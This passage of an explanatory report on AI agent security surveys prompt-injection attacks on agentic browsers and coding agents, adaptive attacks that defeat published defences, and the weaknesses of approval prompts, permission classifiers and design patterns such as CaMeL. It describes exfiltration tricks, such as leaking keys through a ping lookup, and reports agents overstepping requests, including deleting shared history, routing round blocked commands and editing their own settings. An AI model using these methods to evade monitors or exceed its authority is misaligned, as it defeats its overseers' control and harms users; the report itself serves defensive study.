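These are researchers' tests, so they show what is possible, not how often users encounter it. But criminals have used a related method. Zenity found a campaign involving "skills", packages of instructions that users add to an agent. Attackers copied legitimate skills, waited for the copies to build up a clean record, and then added instructions to search for passwords and access keys. The affected family of skills had been installed well over a million times before the hosting companies removed it, though this is not a count of victims. Developers had chosen to install these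 skills, whereas the Comet attack used a stranger's comment.

### What happens when the attacker can adapt

Researchers have proposed many ways to make models resist injected instructions, and often report that almost no attacks get through. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve such defences, ten for prompt injection and two for jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to make the model break its developer's rules.

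Most of the original evaluations used a fixed collection of known attacks, or a generic search program with a small computing budget. The new study used adaptive attackers, who change their method in response to the defence. In its automated attacks, a program proposed text, scored how close the target came to doing what the attacker wanted, and used the score to produce better versions. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat defences by hand.

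| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Result under automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and directs the model's attention to it | Over 95% of attacks succeeded |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% succeeded |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% succeeded |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Succeeded in every case tested |
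| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model looks for malicious text | Over 90% succeeded against each |
| PIGuard | A separate model looks for malicious text | 71% succeeded |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its actions | 76% succeeded, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

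Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The two jailbreak defences did no better than the others, as attacks on them succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. People succeeded in every scenario the researchers gave them. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time.

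A fixed test overstates safety because its attacks don't change in response to the defence. Developers may train a model on those attacks or similar ones, in which case the test measures how well the model recognises familiar attacks. A real attacker can study the finished product and look for a weakness its developers did not anticipate. For example, MELON relies on a malicious instruction producing the same action in both of its runs, so an attacker who knows this can write an instruction that takes effect only in the real run.

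Low success rates can also mislead when attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Adaptive attackers do better because they learn from their failures.

The researchers deliberately allowed large computing budgets, and when testing detectors they showed the attacker the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The study's high percentages therefore don't measure how often an ordinary malicious page would succeed. Someone who leaves a comment on Reddit gets no such feedback from a stranger's browser, though they can install the same browser and practise on their own copy. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing the defences with one another, since they used different tests. They still see some value in detectors, which are easy to add and can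 stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Do newer models resist better?

According to Bargury, the main protection in the products Zenity attacked is the model's safety training. Some evidence suggests that better models help. *ClawTrap* (Zhao and Cui, 2026) tested the agent OpenClaw by interfering with its network traffic and found a clear difference between weaker and stronger models. The adaptive study doesn't show how well current models perform, because it dates from October 2025 and used older ones, including Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

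An attack called HashJack places instructions after the "#" in a web address. The browser doesn't send this part of the address to the website, so the instructions reach neither the site nor a network filter. Particle.news' *‘HashJack’ Exposes AI Browser Weakness as Microsoft and Perplexity Patch, Google Declines* reports that Claude for Chrome and Atlas resisted the attack, while Comet could be made to leak user data. Microsoft and Perplexity released fixes in autumn 2025. Google classified the behaviour in Gemini as intended and of low severity.

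But by January 2026, Zenity had reported successful attacks on both Claude in Chrome and Atlas to their developers. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser the team had tested, with no access to local files and confirmation steps for sensitive actions. A single planted comment still redirected it. Resistance to HashJack protected users who met that attack, but it did not predict how either product would fare against a different one a few months later.

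## Do approval prompts work, and can a second model do the checking?

A web page can still mislead a well-trained model, so designers want something other than that model to check each action before the harness carries it out. This can be the user, who responds to an approval prompt, or a second model, called a permission classifier. When Anthropic made a classifier the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it based much of its case on an experiment comparing the classifier with people.

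### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

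Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved and allowed six that a person refused. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
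| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A harness that ran a command only if both the tester and the classifier approved it would stop 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Adding the person raises the share stopped by about half a percentage point but requires a prompt for every command.

People also helped least where the classifier failed. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but 5% of those it allowed (six of 116). If people's errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too.

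The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, and older research on security warnings found that repetition reduces attention. But Anthropic's account doesn't describe how the vendor chose when to insert the command, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

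The account also omits how many harmless commands the testers refused and how many the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. These figures matter because a checker that refused everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. Their expertise is also unclear, and someone who can't read a shell command has no basis for refusing it. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, while a chart caption quoted by Willison calls them paid developers. The 13.6% figure may well understate what a careful developer would catch on their own project, but the size of the difference can't be determined from the study.

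### How people answer prompts in their own work

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. That figure alone proves little about how carefully they review, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 commands in 100 were harmless. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure alertness to danger. It does suggest that users read a proposal when it describes the work as a whole and includes choices they could disagree with.

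Independent studies of approval prompts rely mostly on what developers report about themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent.

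In the same survey, though, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that is accurate, people are more careful with the requests that matter most. But Anthropic's testers approved 86% of commands that were clearly dangerous. Either the testers were less careful than developers are at work, or developers overestimate how careful they are.

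*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers some support for the second explanation. In this controlled study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with defects that caused no visible failure. Participants were often highly confident when they missed these defects, and some had evidence of a defect but misread it. The support is indirect because participants were reviewing finished work, not answering approval prompts.

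Developers who review generated code carefully don't necessarily review an agent's actions carefully before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Code review can't compensate for this, because an agent that reads a password file may leave no trace in the code.

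Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action.

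Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to readily approve four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The sample is not representative, and the researchers treat all these associations as exploratory. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing bots, duplicates and people who answered too quickly.

### Prompts that people can't judge

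Even a rested user can't assess a request that gives too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Products use richer displays, such as diffs and abstract plans, for file edits and plans, but most prompts are about commands.

A short command can also run a lot of code that the prompt doesn't show, since approving a project's setup script permits whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). The paper argues that uninformative prompts lead people to switch approval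 off. If so, more of these prompts would make matters worse.

People do much better when prompts are few and readable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and follow-up tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

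| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The 59.6% isn't comparable with the testers' 13.6%. More than a third of Yan's actions were out of bounds, so participants saw them often, and the session lasted only about 11 minutes. The actions were also milder than a dangerous command. In the group that decided everything, 88% approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

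In the group with the model, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participant, along with three that the task required, and participants then approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had blocked those ten actions itself, it would have stopped every case of overreach but also obstructed three legitimate steps. The model made one fixed set of decisions about 18 scripted actions, so this result is weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere. But it does show that a good detector loses much of its value if its only response is to ask someone.

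Writing rules in advance didn't help. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The evidence for this group is somewhat weaker because Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor indicator of actual protection.

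*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. Its simulations suggest that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe. The tester study allows a rough version of the calculation. If people refuse 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% after 50 prompts, a filter that keeps them fresh could pass on only about 30% of the dangerous commands and they would still refuse as many as tired reviewers who see them all. This holds only if the number of prompts causes the decline.

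### How the classifier decides

Auto mode does not send every action to its classifier. In its March 2026 account of the design, Anthropic describes three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Check before running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, other tools that can't change anything, and commands covered by the user's narrow allow-rules | None |
| 2 | Creating or editing files inside the project folder | None; the user can review and undo edits through version control |
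| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, files elsewhere on the machine, and starting helper agents | The classifier |

For an action in the third tier, the classifier first acts as a fast filter. It outputs a single token, either block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. An allowed action runs immediately. If the filter flags the action, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower, more expensive reasoning is needed only occasionally. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March.

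Its instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside and switching off logging. They also list exceptions and define which systems are trusted. By default, only the code repository the user is working in is trusted. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

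The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and everything the tools returned. Anthropic withholds the explanations because an agent could make a persuasive but false argument, such as a claim that the user had implicitly agreed. Removing the tool results keeps most hostile text away from the classifier. If an email tells the travel assistant to send a passport scan to a stranger, the classifier receives only the user's request to book a flight and the assistant's attempt to send the scan, which it can block. Google Chrome has a comparable second model, the User Alignment Critic.

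This design deprives the classifier of context. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a query or made it up. Anthropic tested the alternatives on its collection of overeager actions and found that adding explanations and tool results made the classifier perform worse. When shown only tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

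A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they appear to contain an injection. An attacker therefore has to get past the probe, redirect the agent and get it to take an action that the classifier rates as consistent with the user's request.

Helper agents need an extra check. A helper gets its instructions from the main agent, so whatever it does may look like something its "user" requested. The classifier therefore compares the task with the user's original request when the main agent hands it over, while that request is still available. It also reviews the helper's actions at the end, in case something the helper read has redirected it.

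A blocked agent is told why and instructed to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the process if nobody is there to ask, as in a scheduled job.

### Error rates and a worked example

In March, Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocked harmless actions (false positives) and allowed dangerous ones (misses). The harmless actions came from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The dangerous actions came from two sets. One contained 52 overeager actions from real sessions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and the other contained 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

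| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes most of the false positives but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had correctly flagged. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is based on only about nine misses out of 52. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a percentage estimated from a small sample, is roughly 9% to 30%.

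If an agent attempted 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, the classifier would block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions and let through three or four of the dangerous ones. It would let through about two dangerous actions at one end of the interval and about six at the other. The 20 is illustrative, because Anthropic hasn't published how often agents attempt something dangerous.

In this example, about seven in ten blocks are mistakes. They do little harm, since the agent usually finds another way, but they make the number of blocks a poor measure of safety. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that roughly 10% of sessions at the payroll software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of just 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of a block, so Gusto's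 figure could come entirely from false positives.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user might tell an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The action is related to the request, but the request doesn't cover that much damage. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

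Agents also struggle to work out what a user has authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark of harmless tasks on which an agent may do more than the user asked. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, summarises the results from about 7,500 runs. When the researchers removed a sentence stating the task's limits, Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour rose from zero to 17.1%. OpenHands, an agent framework that asks before continuing, had a substantially lower rate than the more permissive Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The products differ in other ways too, so asking first may not explain the whole gap.

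Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The tester study doesn't contradict this, because it measured how people typically respond to prompts rather than how well a careful reviewer can do.

### Later tests of auto mode

For the August announcement, Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved severe harm that the user had not requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

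These real consequences are more relevant than answers in a test environment. But users chose which mode to work in, and they may have chosen according to risk. One engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when working on production systems and checks each tool call himself. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more severe accidents simply because they involve more dangerous work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm per session in either mode.

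Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used a first set of successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

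The retest is good evidence that the improvements weren't limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. An attacker who studies the strengthened version could also exceed 7%, since adaptive attacks succeeded much more often than fixed tests against earlier defences.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in Claude Code and Codex. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each against every model, and Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand.

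| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Full Access | 19.03% |

The Claude result provides little evidence about the classifier, because the models themselves resisted almost every attack even with permission checks bypassed, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. If the average success rate without those checks covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The Codex figures are better evidence about the value of a second model, since Auto-review removed about 70% of the successful attacks.

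The attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the firm didn't adapt them to the models in the test. It also used its own browser connection, so the results don't cover the companies' browser extensions. These differences may explain why Claude Code did so well here even though Zenity had successfully attacked Claude in Chrome. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change its result.

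Willison accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package when a project's instructions present the installation as a normal step.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's reviewer has a narrower job, because the sandbox handles most actions first. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer assesses requests such as commands that need extra permissions, blocked network connections, file edits outside permitted folders and visits to new websites. Codex's requests to control other applications on the computer still go directly to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer should block actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security in lasting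 ways and causing serious irreversible damage. The policy is public, so outsiders can at least inspect it.

Trębacz and colleagues separate the reviewer from the agent because an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. In their tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. It correctly refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections in three attack categories. Adding destructive deletions and data tampering lowered the refusal rate for injections to 90.2%, although the researchers often judged that the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

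The 99.1% comes from requests that users had approved, so it measures agreement with people who may have been approving without careful review. The 90.3% comes from artificial cases, which may be easier or harder than real overeager actions, so it can't be compared with Claude's 83% on the latter. During testing, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. OpenAI warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and won't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Trajectory Labs' test, which a competitor paid for, is the closest thing to an outside check on Auto-review in this evidence.

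### Gaps in coverage and shared blind spots

An independent test of auto mode produced much worse results than Anthropic's. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's intention clear but left the action's exact target, scope or risk unclear. They judged 253 actions that changed something and found auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority.

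Part of this was a gap in coverage, because 36.8% of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing files that recorded a system's state. The miss rate was highest for clean-up tasks, at 92.9% of excessive actions. A better classifier can't fix this, because it never receives these edits. Anthropic exempts them because users can undo them later. That reasoning works well for source code but less well for a file that controls a running system.

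The classifier also made many errors on the 160 actions it did receive, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues describe this as a stress test on a different kind of work, not as a contradiction of Anthropic's figures. The test dates from April, before Anthropic's August improvements. Both the test and Anthropic's own review of misses found that the classifier had trouble deciding how far a vague request extends.

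A second model may also repeat the agent's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Both findings are a concern for auto mode, in which one Claude model checks another. If an agent assumes that a job with a similar name is the one the user meant, a related model may accept that assumption.

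*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that a model can judge an action differently merely because the context implies that the model itself produced it. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer. Withholding the agent's explanations, as auto mode does, removes one source of influence on the classifier, but not the habits that two models acquired through similar training.

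None of these three papers tested a deployed permission classifier, so the size of the problem in auto mode is unknown. In the tester study, people and the classifier missed many of the same commands, so shared errors aren't limited to related models. One useful experiment would be to give the 110 commands that both missed to a model from another company. Anthropic reports no such comparison in its March or August account.

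Some companies don't rely on the classifier to stop their most dangerous commands. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use auto mode for long overnight jobs, but their settings block commands such as recursive deletion outright.

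## Can limits be enforced outside the model?

Nuro's block on recursive deletion works even when a model misjudges the command, because the harness enforces it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that an agent's security should rest on such limits. Designers should treat the model as untrusted and check its requests at the action boundary, meaning every interface the agent can use to read files, run commands, access the network or store something for later.

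The paper also rejects a second model as the enforcer. Nobody can write down exactly which actions a permission classifier will allow, so nobody can prove that it will apply the intended policy. A written policy is also easier to strengthen, because everything it blocked stays blocked when an administrator narrows the set of permitted actions. In contrast, the strengthened version of Claude Code's classifier missed a few attacks that the old one had caught.

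### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

As evidence, the paper examines eleven attacks on real products and sorts them by the security principles they violated. Each violated at least two.

| Principle | Attacks that violated it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | Microsoft 365 Copilot hid private data in a link, and the user's click sent it to the attacker |
| Least privilege | 6 | Devin, a coding agent, had a testing tool that could put its entire file system online |
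| Complete mediation | 3 | A command-line tool printed hidden control codes, which the user's terminal obeyed |
| Protection of the trusted computing base from tampering | 2 | Amp, another coding agent, edited its own settings to let more commands run automatically |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | A web page got an agent to paste a malicious command into a terminal, a trick already used on people |

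The attack on Claude Code began with an instruction hidden in a code file. It directed the agent to read secret access keys from a settings file and then run `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly let `ping` run without it. `ping` first looks up the other computer's name on the internet. The agent put the keys into that name, so the lookup sent them to the attacker's server.

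The paper counts this as a failure of least privilege, because the agent could run `ping` with any name, whatever the task. It was also a failure of information flow. Removing `ping` from the list of automatic commands would fix this leak. A rule that nothing derived from the keys may leave the machine would also cover commands the developers hadn't thought of, but it is much harder to enforce because the keys passed through the model between the file and the command.

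The eleven attacks aren't a representative sample. One security researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported ten of them, and the paper lists his blog among its affiliations. The kinds of attack he looks for may partly explain why all eleven involved information flow. The paper's classification of the attacks is also approximate, since its discussion of an attack on ChatGPT's memory feature includes a least-privilege violation that its summary table omits. The paper argues that the principles could have prevented these attacks, but it doesn't build or test the defences.

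### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A developer can apply a rough form of information flow control without labelling any data, by looking at what an agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison argued that users who connect tools from different sources can assemble this combination without noticing. A single tool can also provide all three capabilities. One GitHub connector could read public comments, open private code and publish changes, so a stranger's comment could lead an agent to publish private code.

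The trifecta covers only theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to agents that change things, such as by deleting files or spending money. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
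- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised by a person who approves its actions or by "another reliable means of validation". A new session starts with a fresh context, so text from the old session can't influence it.

The flight-booking assistant has all three properties. It reads email from strangers, has access to the mailbox and the stored card, and makes purchases. Each property can be removed, but each removal has a drawback.

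| Property removed | What changes | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | The assistant reads only email from approved senders and pages from a trusted airline | Fare comparison across the web, and any message from an organiser who hasn't written before |
| B: sensitive access | It works in a browser with no mailbox, saved logins or card | The user has to find the conference dates and pay |
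| C: external effects | It can read mail and pages but can't book, send messages or visit addresses of its own making | The user has to make the booking |

Accepting messages only from approved senders doesn't fully remove untrusted input (A), because an approved sender can forward a message from someone else. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests restricting the ability to change state or communicate externally (C). The assistant would ask for confirmation before any reservation or payment, and would visit only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, never ones it had constructed. The second restriction would have stopped the ChatGPT leak through an invisible image.

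In this design, the assistant can still book, but a person must approve the booking. The protection therefore has all the weaknesses of approval prompts, although a single prompt showing a date, a route and a price is easier to judge than the fiftieth shell command someone has been asked to approve that day.

Another option is to divide the task between two sessions. The first could search the open web without access to private data and return only a flight number. A fresh session could then buy that flight with the stored card. A malicious page might still influence which flight the first session chose, but a flight number is too short to contain an instruction, so the page couldn't use it to make the second session do anything else.

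Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because it covers more than data theft. He soon added that Meta's diagram wrongly marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and external effects as safe, since this pair can do harm even without private data. For example, a malicious page might lead an assistant with no access to the user's accounts to send hundreds of false enquiries to a hotel. He conceded that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

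The other pairs can also cause harm. An assistant that only reads might repeat a scammer's false claim about an airline. One that reads only trusted material might cancel a colleague's booking by mistake. Meta acknowledges such cases. It warns that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it shouldn't replace least privilege. It also notes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning.

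Each property is also a matter of degree. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) grades agents on seven dimensions, including how far their inputs can be trusted and how sensitive their data are. An assistant that reads one airline's website and one folder of mail would fall in the middle on both. The Rule of Two might class it with an assistant that reads the whole web and ten years of mail, although an attacker could do much less with the more limited assistant.

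### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

The Rule of Two limits what a whole session can do. A finer-grained approach lets an agent use untrusted data but prevents that data from determining its actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle behind it: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to guarantee this with current language models, so its designs restrict what an agent can do.

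*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the harness stores the summary under a label such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model can ask the harness to display `$email-summary-1` to the user without reading the text.

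This protects the choice of actions but not the data used in them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document there. But if an attacker has altered the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document to the attacker.

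Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). The privileged model, or planner, turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program line by line. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks a security policy before each action.

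Suppose the traveller asks, "Pay the Lisbon hotel's invoice. It's in my email." Without having read the invoice, the planner might write this simplified program:

```
email = find_email("Lisbon hotel invoice")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number and amount", email)
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The user's policy allows payments of up to €400 to accounts the user has saved. The interpreter runs the first line and marks the email as untrusted, because anyone could have sent it. The quarantined model extracts an account number and an amount of €180. Both values came from the email, so the interpreter marks them as untrusted too. Before the payment, it checks the account number against the user's saved accounts and finds that it matches the hotel's. The amount is also below the limit, so the payment goes ahead without prompting the user.

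Suppose an attacker has sent a false invoice with a hidden instruction to return a different account number. The quarantined model returns that number, but it has no tools and can't change the program. When the interpreter reaches the same payment line, it finds that the user hasn't saved the attacker's account, and it either refuses the payment or asks the user, who then has to decide whether an unfamiliar number belongs to the hotel. If the attacker had instead kept the hotel's account number and raised the amount to €390, the payment would have satisfied the policy.

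CaMeL protects its planner from hostile text but otherwise trusts it. A planner that misunderstands the request can write a bad program, and an overeager one may add steps nobody asked for. Only the interpreter's policy limits such programs.

### Results with CaMeL

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with prompt injections planted in the data. According to Willison, CaMeL's developers wrote that their approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo but that prompt injection wasn't fully solved.

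Later tests confirm CaMeL's security and show how much it can limit an agent's usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the rival system the paper introduces. SecureClaw let a few attacks through. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code for the comparison and had an interest in the outcome, so CaMeL may be able to complete more than 30% of the tasks.

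CaMeL's results depend on how well the tools are documented. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by looking at it, but CaMeL's planner must write code to handle the output before seeing any. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify the format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed these formats added to the descriptions to be reasonably useful, and reports that the original tests included them too. The paper describes this as a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

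*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows how much of the protection comes from the policy checks. With one model and the checks switched off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded. Switching the checks on blocked every attack, but the number of completed tasks fell sharply. In two tests without the checks, an injection even took control of the agent's actions, which separating the two models should prevent. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planner had written a loop that carried out whatever the file specified.

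The same paper examines the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a document, a kind of case that CaMeL's threat model excluded. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark's automatic scoring counted as a successful attack. Other systems that track information flow had trouble with the same cases, so the cause is probably not a defect in CaMeL. If a user tells an agent to obey a document, a label showing that the instructions came from the document doesn't show whether the user would want them followed.

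### Does strict enforcement mean fewer approvals?

Strict systems appear to perform poorly when researchers count only completed tasks. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report a loss in task completion of up to 30% on AgentDojo, but they consider the usual comparison unfair because it gives the strict system no human help while the unprotected agent acts as if someone had already approved everything. In practice, many products ask a person before any consequential action, but a system that can prove an action complies with policy doesn't need to ask.

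The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, propose two measures. The human-in-the-loop load, or HITL load, is the total number of times a person must step in, counted over the tasks the agent completes. The task completion rate at *k*, written TCR@*k*, is the share of all tasks completed with at most *k* interventions each. If *v* is the number of actions in a task that break the policy, then:

- HITL load = the sum of *v* over all completed tasks
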